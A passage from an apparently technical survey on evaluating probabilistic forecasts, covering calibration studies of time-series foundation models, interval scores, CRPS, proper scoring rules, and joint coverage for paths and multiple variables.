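| Heart rate, every second | 4.8–7.7 | 12.1 | 20.4 |
| Reported crime, daily | 1.4–3.5 | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| Patents, monthly | 15.4–25.9 | 24.2 | 24.7 |

The foundation models' errors were mostly near or below 5 points except on patents, a level that Adler and colleagues loosely treat as good. No foundation model was consistently best. The study also compared the stated and observed coverage of central intervals. Every model was overconfident on patents. On the other datasets, the foundation models were not consistently overconfident or underconfident, while both baselines were underconfident. Adler and colleagues suggest that the foundation models' results are due to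 their training loss, the pinball loss, which directly rewards correct quantiles.

The comparison with ARIMA is less convincing than the foundation models' own scores. On a control series of pure random noise, a fitted ARIMA model should produce almost perfect intervals, but its intervals were about twice as wide as the true ones. A second control series followed the same rule as the artificial series, with coefficient 0.9 and smaller noise. ARIMA had the best point forecasts there, but its calibration error was 12.2 points, against 0.8 to 3.3 for the foundation models. Because random noise suits ARIMA, the doubled width probably comes from how the study converted ARIMA's output into quantiles, so the baseline figures may understate what ARIMA can do.

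The study also replaced the last layer of the foundation models, which turns the network's internal state into a distribution. Versions that output a single normal distribution were consistently underconfident. Versions that output quantiles, heavy-tailed distributions or mixtures of distributions had lower errors, which were similar across the three.

### Fourteen models on 55 datasets

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, from November 2026, tested more models on more data and reported all the levels of detail described above. It covers 14 models and 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark that includes energy, traffic, weather, finance and sales data. The table gives the errors for seven of the models, in percentage points averaged over the 55 configurations.

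| Model | Pooled | Per horizon, averaged | Worst horizon | Conditional on the predicted quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 15.8 | 12.3 |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | 5.1 | 8.0 | 14.9 | 12.0 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 16.5 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 17.1 | 12.5 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 19.4 | 14.9 |
| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 24.1 | 19.6 |

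The horizon-wise error was larger than the pooled error for 98% of model-dataset pairs, by 40% on average. Sundial, which builds its intervals from randomly generated future paths, had the largest errors at every level of detail. Its 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. Drawing 500 paths per forecast instead of 100 barely changed the results, so the problem is the spread of the paths rather than their number.

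Finer divisions also pick up more chance variation, since each group contains fewer forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have a positive error at each horizon and a larger one after conditioning. The study therefore compared each difference with the difference that chance alone would produce. Among pairs with enough data to test, the gap between pooled and horizon-wise error was statistically significant in 82%, and the gap between horizon-wise and conditional error in 65%. Chance accounted for roughly half or more of the conditional gap for most models, so the last column of the table overstates how much coverage varies with the forecast.

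The study's other examples showed the same pattern as the pollution forecasts. The forecasts were too extreme in both directions, so outcomes fell below the lower limit too often when the model predicted high values and above the upper limit too often when it predicted low ones. The method used to estimate conditional error can detect this pattern but can miss the opposite one, so a small estimated conditional error does not rule out a fault. A simple recalibration of the stated probabilities reduced the pooled errors much more than the conditional ones.

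### Longer horizons

Many foundation models produce a fixed number of steps at once and reach longer horizons by feeding their forecasts back in (autoregressive forecasting). This can make intervals much too narrow. Suppose a model uses the true rule of the artificial series but forecasts one step at a time and feeds back only the mean. It computes each step as if the previous forecast were an observed value, so its predicted standard deviation is 1 at every horizon. This makes it the same as the fixed-width forecaster, whose coverage falls to 53% at 24 steps. If the model instead produces six steps at once, its predicted standard deviation drops back to 1 at horizon 7, where its 90% interval covers 59% of outcomes. Coverage recovers to 85% at horizon 12. Producing more steps at once makes these drops less frequent.

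By default, Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM feed only a mean or median back into the model to forecast the next block of steps. Adler and colleagues tested two methods that carry some of the uncertainty forward, with forecasts 256 steps ahead on four of their datasets. The branching method continues the forecast separately from each of the nine predicted quantiles and merges the results. The trajectory method draws random values from the predicted distribution and continues 100 such paths. All the models that used either method were overconfident. With branching and blocks of 16 or 32 steps, stated coverage often exceeded observed coverage by more than 15 points. Longer blocks and the trajectory method reduced the overconfidence. Sampled paths still lack the dependence between neighbouring values found in real data, because the models forecast the steps within a block separately, so the next block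 starts from an unrealistic history. TiRex and YingLong can forecast all 256 steps without this feedback. They tended to be better calibrated and were not significantly over- or underconfident.

The November 2026 study reports a similar decline with the horizon in its appendix. On the 21 configurations that have short, medium and long tasks, the errors in percentage points, averaged over models, were:

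| Task | Average number of steps | Pooled | Per horizon, averaged | Worst horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 49 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 13.0 |
| Medium | 491 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 26.0 |
| Long | 737 | 9.7 | 14.4 | 29.7 |

The gap between pooled and horizon-wise error nearly tripled, from 1.7 to 4.7 points. Pooling therefore hides the most error at long horizons, where calibration is worst. The values in the worst-horizon column are partly due to the larger number of horizons, because the maximum of 737 noisy errors tends to exceed the maximum of 49.

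In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas found large differences in coverage between models as the horizon grew. On second-by-second vehicle counts at a road junction in Romania, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 were almost perfectly calibrated over 10 steps, but over 1,800 steps their 80% intervals contained only about 7% and 24% of outcomes, respectively. Coverage for Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed within 6 percentage points of the nominal level at all horizons. The 1,800-step results rest on only two forecasts per model, because the series has 7,478 observations and the test design needs 4,500 for each forecast and moves forward by 1,800. On hourly electricity load in Poland, where many more forecasts fit, Sundial was also strongly overconfident, with roughly a third of outcomes inside its 80% intervals.

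### Two verdicts on similar numbers

Adler and colleagues conclude that foundation models are well calibrated, while the November 2026 study describes widespread miscalibration. But the two studies' measurements are close for the versions of TiRex and Chronos-Bolt that both tested. The pooled errors of these models average 5.6 and 5.8 points over Adler and colleagues' six datasets, and are 5.0 and 5.1 points on the 55 configurations. The agreement is partly luck, because about half of each six-dataset average comes from the patents data alone. However, Adler and colleagues also checked a subset of GIFT-Eval and found similar results.

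The studies reach different conclusions mainly because they use different standards. Adler and colleagues pool the horizons and test whether foundation models do better than ARIMA and N-BEATS. The November study checks whether the stated probabilities hold at each horizon and for each kind of forecast, and by that standard the same models have errors of 8 to 12 points. It also includes Sundial and Chronos-T5, two of the worst-calibrated families, which Adler and colleagues did not test. The main results of both studies are for fairly short forecasts (64 steps in one, an average of 49 in the other on the configurations in the table above), and in both, calibration gets worse at longer horizons.

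## Interval width, interval scores and distribution scores

On the artificial series, the informed and long-run-mean forecasters' intervals both cover 90% of outcomes at every horizon, but one step ahead the informed interval is 3.29 wide and the long-run-mean interval is 7.55. The narrowness of intervals or predictive distributions is called sharpness. It depends only on the forecasts, so a tester can measure it before any outcome is known, usually as the average interval width.

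### The sharpest calibrated forecast

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose a rule for using width and coverage together: make the predictive distributions as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. They illustrate it with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. Each time, the computer draws a number μ from a standard normal distribution, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. Four forecasters compete:

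| Forecaster | Distribution issued | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | The true one | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Hamill's | At random: centre 0.5 too high, centre 0.5 too low, or standard deviation 1.3 | 89.5% | 3.62 |
| Unfocused | Half the true one, half a copy shifted by 1 up or down | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Climatological | The overall distribution of outcomes | 90.7% | 4.65 |

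All four forecasters have nearly flat PIT histograms, so calibration checks barely separate them, but the ideal forecaster has the narrowest intervals. Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, add that the forecaster should maximize sharpness "on the basis of the available information set", so a calibrated forecaster with wide intervals may have less information than a competitor.

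The rule can fail if "calibrated" means only a flat PIT histogram, as Gneiting and colleagues show with a general construction. Suppose volatile days, with standard deviation 1, alternate with calm days, with standard deviation 0.25. A forecaster issues an equal mixture of two normal distributions, with standard deviations 1 and 0.5 on volatile days and 0.5 and 0.25 on calm days. The 90% intervals cover 81% of outcomes on volatile days and 99% on calm days, which averages to 90%, and the PIT histogram is exactly flat. The intervals have an average width of 1.96, compared with 2.06 for those from the true distributions, so under the rule this forecaster ranks above one who issues the true distribution every day, despite misjudging the uncertainty on every day.

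A more common difficulty is that real intervals are rarely calibrated. At 24 steps, the fixed-width forecaster's intervals are 3.29 wide and cover 53% of outcomes, while the compromise forecaster's are 6.88 wide and cover 87%. Neither reaches 90%, so the rule excludes both and does not rank them. Ranking them requires deciding how much extra width a given gain in coverage justifies.

### The interval score

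The interval score sets this exchange rate. For an interval from L to U with nominal level 1 − α, and an outcome y,

interval score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

The distance is 0 when the interval contains the outcome, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance adds 20 to the score. Suppose the artificial series stands at 3 and the next value is 5. The informed interval ends at 4.345, so its score is 3.29 + 20 × 0.655 = 16.4. The long-run-mean interval ends at 3.774 and scores 7.55 + 20 × 1.226 = 32.1.

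The factor 2/α makes the correct interval the best one to issue. Raising the upper limit of a 90% interval by a small step adds that step to the width every time, but reduces the penalty by 20 times the step whenever the outcome lies above the limit. The change lowers the expected score as long as the outcome has more than a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the limit, so the best upper limit is the 95% quantile. By the same argument, the best lower limit is the 5% quantile.

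A score is proper if, on average, no forecast scores better than the true distribution or, for intervals, its true quantiles. It is strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse on average. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the interval score back to work by Dunsmore and Winkler around 1970.

The table gives the average interval score on the artificial series alongside the earlier measures:

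| Forecaster | Horizon | RMSE | Coverage of 90% interval | Width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 1 | 1.00 | 90% | 3.29 | 4.1 |
| Long-run mean | 1 | 2.29 | 90% | 7.55 | 9.5 |
| Fixed-width | 1 | 1.00 | 90% | 3.29 | 4.1 |
| Informed | 6 | 1.94 | 90% | 6.39 | 8.0 |
| Long-run mean | 6 | 2.29 | 90% | 7.55 | 9.5 |
| Fixed-width | 6 | 1.94 | 60% | 3.29 | 11.9 |
| Informed | 24 | 2.29 | 90% | 7.52 | 9.4 |
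| Long-run mean | 24 | 2.29 | 90% | 7.55 | 9.5 |
| Fixed-width | 24 | 2.29 | 53% | 3.29 | 15.9 |

The interval score reflects both the fixed-width forecaster's fault, which does not affect RMSE, and the long-run-mean forecaster's, which does not affect coverage. At horizon 24, the fixed-width forecaster's score consists of 3.3 for width and 12.6 for misses. The compromise forecaster scores 6.9 at horizon 1, where its intervals are too wide, and 9.5 at horizon 24, where its 87% coverage raises the score only 0.1 above that of perfect intervals. The trivial forecaster has an infinite average score because its intervals are unbounded nine times in ten.

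The score also corrects the failure of the sharpness rule on alternating volatile and calm days. The forecaster with the narrower intervals scores 2.86, and the true distributions score 2.58. Gneiting and Raftery report a similar case from a simulated series whose noise grows as the series moves away from a certain level. They compared three kinds of 95% interval over 100,000 forecasts:

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
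|---|---|---|---|
| From the true distribution each time | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| From the overall distribution of the series | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Designed for the smallest average width at 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The third design saves width when the noise is large, because coverage then requires wider intervals. At the noisiest times, the interval shrinks to a single point.

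The interval score is in the units of the data, so averaging it over variables or horizons raises the same weighting problems as averaging squared errors.

### Intervals with only a nominal level

The argument for the factor 2/α assumes that a 90% interval should leave 5% of the probability on each side. A forecaster asked only for "a 90% interval" might leave 2% below and 8% above. Askanazi and colleagues call the problem of choosing between two long sequences of intervals "difficult, and perhaps unsolvable" when the researcher knows only their nominal level.

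If both sequences meet Christoffersen's conditions, the researcher should prefer the shorter intervals. Askanazi and colleagues derive this from a game in which the forecaster is penalized for width, and an adversary sets the penalty for insufficient coverage after seeing the interval. The adversary makes that penalty infinite for any shortfall, so the forecaster chooses the shortest interval that reaches 90% coverage. This is too harsh for ranking real intervals, because an interval with 89.9% coverage gets the same penalty as one with 10%, and two intervals that both fall short cannot be ranked.

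If intervals are scored by their average width plus a fixed penalty for each percentage point of missing coverage, the right penalty depends on the unknown distribution. On the artificial series, a penalty of 0.097 makes the correct 90% interval the best choice one step ahead. At 24 steps the errors are more spread out, and the same penalty makes an interval with only 69% coverage the best choice. Casella's paradox is a related fault. Suppose the score is 0.2 times the width, minus 1 for each hit, and lower is better. The correct 90% interval then scores −0.24 at horizon 1 and 0.60 at horizon 24. A single-point interval scores 0, so it beats the correct interval at the longer horizon.

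Askanazi and colleagues want a measure that gives the shortest calibrated interval the best expected score and that a tester can compute without knowing the true process or the quantiles the forecasters used. None of the measures they examine does both in general. The interval score avoids Casella's paradox because its penalty grows with the size of the miss, but it rewards particular quantiles rather than the shortest calibrated interval.

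Their example uses a skewed distribution on the range from 0 to 1, whose density is highest at 0 and falls steadily. The nominal level is 75%, so each unit of distance costs 8:

| Interval | Width | Coverage | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest with 75% coverage | 0.13 | 75% | 0.29 |
| Equal-tailed, with both limits shifted upwards | 0.19 | 70% | 0.26 |

The second interval is wider and covers less, yet it scores better because its limits are closer to the 12.5% and 87.5% quantiles. The shortest interval starts at 0, and all its misses fall above the upper limit. Askanazi and colleagues conclude that forecasters would do better to issue whole predictive distributions, for which good scores exist.

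In *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) answer much of the question by distinguishing three definitions of an interval and checking whether each has a strictly consistent scoring function, as defined earlier for means and medians.

- An equal-tailed interval is the same as a central interval. Many scoring functions are strictly consistent for it. If the score must treat misses above and below alike, and must stay the same when forecasts and outcomes shift together, the interval score is the only choice, up to changes that do not affect rankings.
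- A shortest interval has the smallest width among those with the required coverage. No strictly consistent scoring function exists for it when the possible distributions include certain practically relevant types.
- A modal interval has a fixed width and is placed to contain as much probability as possible. Only one scoring function is strictly consistent for it, again up to changes that do not affect rankings. It counts hits.

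The result for modal intervals means that ranking forecasters by raw coverage is sound only when all of them must issue intervals of the same width.

The proof that no strictly consistent score exists for shortest intervals uses an example. Distribution A spreads 90% of its probability evenly between 0 and 1, and distribution B spreads 90% evenly between 0 and 2. Both spread the remaining 10% evenly between 2 and 5. The shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1 for A and 0 to 2 for B. For any mixture of the two, however small the share of B, it is 0 to 2. If a strictly consistent score existed, the interval from 0 to 1 would have the better expected score under A and the worse one under B. The expected score under a mixture is the weighted average of the scores under A and B, so the two intervals would tie at some mixture. But a tie is impossible, because a strictly consistent score would have to favour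 the interval from 0 to 2 for every mixture.

Brehmer and Gneiting extend this to much broader families, but their argument applies only to distributions with gaps that contain no probability. They leave open whether a suitable score exists when every value is possible, as with mixtures of normal distributions. The loosest requirement, that an interval hold 90% of the probability and no more than necessary, also has no strictly consistent score once the family of distributions is rich enough. This rules out a general solution to the problem of Askanazi and colleagues, where the researcher knows only the nominal level.

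The tester can avoid the problem by asking for the 5% and 95% quantiles instead of "a 90% interval". The shortest and equal-tailed intervals are the same for symmetric distributions with a single peak, such as those of the artificial series, but differ for skewed quantities such as rainfall or sales. If the errors are skewed, conformal intervals that extend equally far to either side of a point forecast can reach 90% coverage without being equal-tailed, and the interval score penalizes this.

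When data are discrete, even perfect intervals can miss the nominal coverage, but the interval score does not have this problem. Suppose that demand is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The 10% quantile can then be 0 or 1, and the 90% quantile can be 2 or 3. This gives four valid central 80% intervals, with coverage between 80% and 100%. All four have an expected interval score of 3. Brehmer and Gneiting point out that a coverage test would eventually reject even perfect forecasts of such data, while comparisons using a consistent score remain valid.

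### Pinball loss and the CRPS

The interval score is a sum of two pinball losses. For a predicted quantile q at any level τ, the pinball loss is

τ × (y − q) if the outcome y is at or above q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

The interval score equals 2/α times the sum of the lower limit's loss at level α/2 and the upper limit's loss at level 1 − α/2. For a 90% interval that contains the outcome, the two losses are 0.05 × (y − L) and 0.05 × (U − y). They add up to 0.05 times the width, so multiplying by 20 gives a score equal to the width.

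An interval uses only two quantiles. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes in the whole predictive distribution, by averaging the pinball loss over all levels between 0 and 1 and doubling the result. Testers of models that output nine quantiles approximate it by averaging over the nine levels. An equivalent definition compares the cumulative distribution function F of the forecast with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

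CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

For a single-number forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so a tester can compare point forecasts and distributions on one scale. For models that generate random future paths, a convenient third form of the CRPS is the average distance between the sampled values and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two sampled values. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe the CRPS as the most popular score for such quantities in meteorology. The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

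For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has a closed form. With z = (y − μ)/σ,

CRPS = σ × [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and φ is its density. In the earlier PIT example, the informed forecast had mean 2.7 and standard deviation 1 and the outcome was 4.0, so z is 1.3 and the CRPS is

1.3 × 0.806 + 2 × 0.171 − 0.564 = 0.83

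The absolute error of the point forecast is 1.3, so the forecaster gets credit for allowing for errors of this size. If the outcome is exactly 2.7, the CRPS is 0.23 rather than 0, because the distribution also put probability on other values. The long-run-mean forecast, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.294, has a CRPS of 2.78 for an outcome of 4.0.

If the normal forecasts are right, the average CRPS is σ/√π, or 0.564σ. If the centre is right but the stated standard deviation is s and the true one is σ, the average is

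√(2(s² + σ²)/π) − s/√π

Six steps ahead, σ is 1.943, but the fixed-width forecaster reports s = 1. Its CRPS is 1.18, compared with 1.10 for the informed forecaster and 1.29 for the long-run-mean forecaster. Their interval scores, in the same order, are 11.9, 8.0 and 9.5. The fixed-width forecaster therefore has a better CRPS than the long-run-mean forecaster but a worse interval score, although both scores are proper.

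The CRPS and the interval score disagree because the CRPS averages over all quantile levels, and the fixed-width forecaster's central quantiles are nearly right. The interval score depends only on the 5% and 95% quantiles, where that forecaster's errors are largest. A third proper score, the logarithmic score, is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. Like the interval score, it is lower, and so better, for the long-run-mean forecaster (2.25) than for the fixed-width forecaster (2.81), because it heavily penalizes outcomes in the far tails of the forecast.

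Waghmare and Ziegel state that a proper score always ranks the true distribution first, but different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. They conclude that the tester must choose a score that suits the application. For example, someone sizing a reserve for the worst 5% of days would do better with the interval score or the pinball loss at level 0.95 than with the CRPS.

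Each of these scores applies to one variable at one horizon. The next section covers joint coverage and scores for whole paths or several variables.

### Accuracy and calibration in one number

A good average score does not imply good calibration. Six steps ahead, the fixed-width forecaster's 90% intervals cover only 60% of outcomes, yet its CRPS equals that of a calibrated normal forecaster with an RMSE of 2.09. The fixed-width forecaster therefore has a better CRPS than any calibrated normal forecaster whose RMSE is more than 8% above its own.

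This is the usual objection to reporting a single score, and Adler and colleagues' calibration study of foundation models measures calibration separately for a similar reason. Besher and colleagues ran many types of methods on the same real-data forecasting tasks and found that calibration, sharpness and accuracy can favour substantially different models.

Gneiting and colleagues recommend proper scores for ranking forecasts because these scores assess calibration and sharpness together. In their simulation, coverage is close to 90% for all four forecasters, so a ranking by calibration alone would not distinguish them. Their average CRPS does differ, at 0.56 for the ideal forecaster, 0.61 for Hamill's, 0.63 for the unfocused and 0.78 for the climatological one.

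A tester who wants to see the parts can split the score. As Waghmare and Ziegel explain, the average of any proper score can be written as

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always issues the overall distribution of the outcomes, so it measures how hard the series is to forecast. Discrimination is the improvement that the information in the forecasts would allow if their probabilities were right. Miscalibration is the part of the score that correcting the probabilities would remove. For the CRPS on the artificial series, the parts are:

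| Forecaster | Horizon | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 6 | 0 | 0.198 | 1.294 | 1.096 |
| Fixed-width | 6 | 0.083 | 0.198 | 1.294 | 1.180 |
| Informed | 24 | 0 | 0.004 | 1.294 | 1.290 |
| Fixed-width | 24 | 0.137 | 0.004 | 1.294 | 1.427 |
| Long-run mean | Any | 0 | 0 | 1.294 | 1.294 |

The split is useful because the two faults need different fixes. Widening the fixed-width forecaster's distributions removes its miscalibration and makes it identical to the informed forecaster. No adjustment to the long-run-mean forecaster's probabilities can help, because its forecasts contain no information about the current state of the series. On real data, the tester has to estimate the corrected probabilities, which is difficult with few forecasts.

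The best score and the nominal coverage can also call for different intervals, even within a single model. Gneiting and Raftery used 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure in the North American Pacific Northwest, each made 48 hours ahead by running a weather model from five different starting points. They issued a normal distribution centred on the average of the five runs, with a standard deviation equal to the spread of the runs times an inflation factor. The factor was the same for every forecast, and they looked for its best value under several criteria:

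| Criterion | Best inflation factor |
|---|---|
| 50% intervals cover 50% of outcomes | 1.78 |
| Best interval score, 50% intervals | 1.56 |
| 90% intervals cover 90% of outcomes | 2.11 |
| Best interval score, 90% intervals | 1.72 |
| Best CRPS | 1.62 |
| Best logarithmic score | 2.41 |

Tuning the 90% intervals for the interval score would give a factor of 1.72 and cover fewer than 90% of outcomes. Raising the factor widens each interval in proportion to the spread of its five runs, so the score is best when the miss rate, weighted by spread, is exactly 10%. The unweighted miss rate is higher, so misses must be more frequent when the five runs agree closely. Gneiting and Raftery report cases in which the spread almost vanished. A single factor cannot correct those cases without making the other intervals too wide, and tuning for the score balances the two errors differently from tuning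 for 90% coverage. Different factors from the two methods are therefore a sign that the intervals have the wrong relative widths.

An improper score can reward forecasts that understate their uncertainty. One such score is the probability that the forecast gave to values within 1 millibar of the outcome. On the same data, the best inflation factor under this score was 0.02, which turns the distribution almost into a point forecast. The sum of the squared error and the predicted variance is also improper. It penalizes both inaccurate and vague forecasts, but the forecaster gets the best score by stating a variance of zero.

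## Coverage of whole paths and several variables at once

Many decisions depend on several future values together. For example, electricity traders on the German intraday market can sell an hour's power at any time in the hours before delivery, and the best moment depends on how the price moves over that period. Joint coverage is the share of cases in which every outcome falls inside its interval. The outcomes can be one variable at several horizons, several variables at one horizon, or several variables at several horizons.

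### 90% at every step

Suppose a forecaster issues intervals for the next 24 steps, and each contains its outcome 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, joint coverage, the share of paths that stay inside the intervals at every step, is 0.9²⁴ ≈ 8%. If the errors move together perfectly, each path is inside at every step or outside at every step, and joint coverage is 90%. Coverage at each horizon is 90% in both cases, so measuring it doesn't show which case applies.

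The artificial series, y(t) = 0.9 y(t−1) + noise, falls in between. Errors at neighbouring horizons share most of their shocks, so their correlation is 0.67 between steps 1 and 2 and close to 0.9 between steps 23 and 24. The informed forecaster's 90% intervals contain both of the first two outcomes 84% of the time and all 24 outcomes roughly 40% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction guarantees joint coverage whatever the dependence between errors, because the chance that at least one interval misses is never larger than the sum of the separate chances. To keep that sum at 10% over 24 steps, each interval may miss only 10%/24 = 0.42% of the time. With normal errors, the half-width rises from 1.645 to about 2.87 standard deviations, an increase of 74%. If the series stands at 3, the informed interval at step 24 grows from (−3.5, 4.0) to (−6.3, 6.8). Joint coverage is then 90.5% if the errors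 are independent and 99.6% if they move together perfectly, so the stronger the dependence, the more the intervals exceed the width needed for 90% joint coverage.

The half-width grows slowly with the number of intervals. Neupane's 38 homes and 30 horizons would need 1,140 simultaneous intervals, with half-widths of 3.92 standard deviations. But with so many intervals, it is difficult to estimate the far tails of the error distribution. Conformal intervals built from past errors need at least 9 errors per horizon for a single 90% interval, but at least 239 per horizon for the Bonferroni version over 24 steps.

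### Joint regions from past errors and sampled paths

A forecaster can avoid most of this cost by measuring how far whole paths have strayed in the past. English, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2024), in *JANET*, do this with a conformal method:

1. For each past path, divide the error at every horizon by the typical size of errors at that horizon, and keep only the largest ratio.
2. Sort these ratios, one per path, and find the value q that the usual conformal rank rule selects.
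3. Around the new forecast, issue an interval at each horizon with a half-width of q times the typical error there.

A path stays inside the region exactly when its largest ratio is at most q, so the rule controls joint coverage directly. Strong dependence between horizons tends to make the largest ratio smaller, which lowers q. Nine past paths are enough for a finite 90% region. With several variables, the largest ratio is taken over both variables and horizons. A second version of the method predicts the typical error from recent history, which makes the region wider in volatile periods.

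A user who can tolerate a few misses can keep the third-largest ratio in step 1 instead of the largest. The region then controls the probability of three or more misses, and its intervals are narrower.

English and colleagues tested JANET on daily COVID-19 cases in UK regions, with forecasts 10 days ahead and a 90% target. Using the same neural network, JANET and a Bonferroni-based conformal method both reached 87.5% joint coverage, but JANET's intervals were 22% narrower (538 against 691). With a different network, allowing up to two misses reduced JANET's width from 682 to 468. Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network, produced intervals 156 wide, and no path stayed entirely inside them.

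The guarantee is exact only if the past paths come from independent series. For a single series, the method rearranges blocks of the calibration data to imitate many paths, and the guarantee becomes approximate. On US GDP growth over four quarters, with an 80% target, joint coverage was 79% for JANET, 83% for Bonferroni, 78% for a bootstrap method and 63% for the Scheffé method, which assumes normal errors. There were only 100 overlapping test windows, so the differences between the first three are within chance variation, but the Scheffé shortfall is probably too large to be due to chance.

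The bootstrap method applies the same idea to simulated paths. It refits or resamples the model many times, which took 91 minutes, compared with 7 for JANET. Models that generate random future paths produce the simulations directly. *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (Chen, Lerch and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to output complete price paths over ten periods before delivery. In simulated trading, these paths led to higher profits than two statistical benchmarks that use the more common approach of modelling each period's distribution first and adding the dependence afterwards.

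A region built from sampled paths is right only if the paths have the right dependence. If a model samples each horizon separately, the region will be almost as wide as Bonferroni's, even when the real errors move together. Models that output nine quantiles per horizon leave the dependence unspecified. *Two-stage Odd Residual Flows for Mean-Preserving Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Madhusudhanan, Klötergens and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that errors are independent across all horizons and variables. Its model still sets a new state of the art on CRPS for most of the datasets tested, because the average CRPS does not measure dependence.

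### Two series that move together

The random walk x and its noisy companion y = x + noise show how the independence assumption can fail. If separate models forecast the two series with the correct error variances, their 90% intervals each cover 90% of outcomes at every horizon. Twelve steps ahead, the error variance is 12 for x and 13.618 for y, but only 1.618 for the gap y − x, because the shared shocks to x cancel.

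A user who treats the two errors as independent adds the variances and gets 25.618. The resulting interval for the gap is about four times too wide, and the mistake grows with the horizon:

| Horizon | Half-width for y − x if errors are treated as independent | Correct half-width | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.3 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 24 | 11.6 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 23.4 | 2.1 | 11.2 |

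For the total x + y, the same assumption makes the interval too narrow. Shared shocks add up instead of cancelling, so at 12 steps a stated 90% interval covers 76% of outcomes. RMSE and the separate coverage of x and y are the same whether or not the forecast includes the correlation. The error shows up only slightly in joint coverage. Both outcomes fall inside their intervals 87% of the time, compared with the 81% that independence implies.

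Station pressure and sea-level pressure are a more extreme pair, almost copies of each other, because meteorologists compute the second from the first. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, forecast both at 96 Korean stations, along with temperature, wind speed and humidity. When they removed the correlations from their model's forecasts and kept each variable's distribution unchanged, the forecast standard deviation of the difference between the two pressures became 9.3 times larger at 1 hour ahead and 31.9 times larger at 48 hours ahead.

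### The energy score and the variogram score

A tester can score the whole joint distribution instead of checking one combination at a time. The energy score extends the CRPS to several values at once. It treats a path, or a set of variables, as a point in a space with one dimension per value:

energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here y is the observed path, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and ‖·‖ is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. The first term rewards draws close to the outcome, and the second rewards spread among the draws. For a single value, the score equals the CRPS. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the energy score, like the CRPS, is strictly proper. Variables measured on larger scales dominate the distance, as they do in a pooled RMSE.

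The variogram score, which Scheuerer and Hamill proposed in 2015, compares differences between pairs of values:

variogram score = Σ w_ij ( |y_i − y_j|^p − E|X_i − X_j|^p )²

The sum runs over pairs i and j, the tester chooses the weights w_ij, and p is often 0.5. The score is proper but not strictly proper, so some wrong forecasts score as well as the true distribution.

The pair x and y shows which errors each score detects. Take the joint forecaster's point forecasts at 12 steps, which have error variances of 12 and 13 and a gap variance of 1. Four forecasters use different distributions around them (lower scores are better):

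| Distribution issued | Coverage of 90% intervals for x and y | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | 90% and 90% | 2.87 | 0.12 |
| Right spreads, errors independent | 90% and 90% | 3.04 | 1.15 |
| The true one, shifted up by 20 for both series | 0% and 0% | 25.4 | 0.12 |
| Errors independent, variance 0.5 for each series | 26% and 25% | 3.56 | 0.12 |

Ignoring a correlation of 0.96 raises the energy score by only 6%, about as much as making all the errors 6% larger. The variogram score rises more than ninefold. However, it does not change when both forecasts are 20 too high, because the shift cancels in the difference between them. It is also the same for the true distribution and the last one in the table, where far too little spread and a missing correlation offset each other exactly.

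Recent applied work therefore uses the two scores together. *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) warns against using the variogram score alone, since it can miss simple biases, and says the energy score's sensitivity to correlation is debated. *Bivariate Postprocessing of Wind Vectors* (2026) also considers the variogram score more sensitive to wrong correlations. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) explains that correlations matter along a path because errors in the spacing between two cars are the running total of errors in their relative speed, and so are strongly correlated over time. It fits the model under each score separately and treats disagreement between the fitted parameters as a sign that the model's correlations are wrong.

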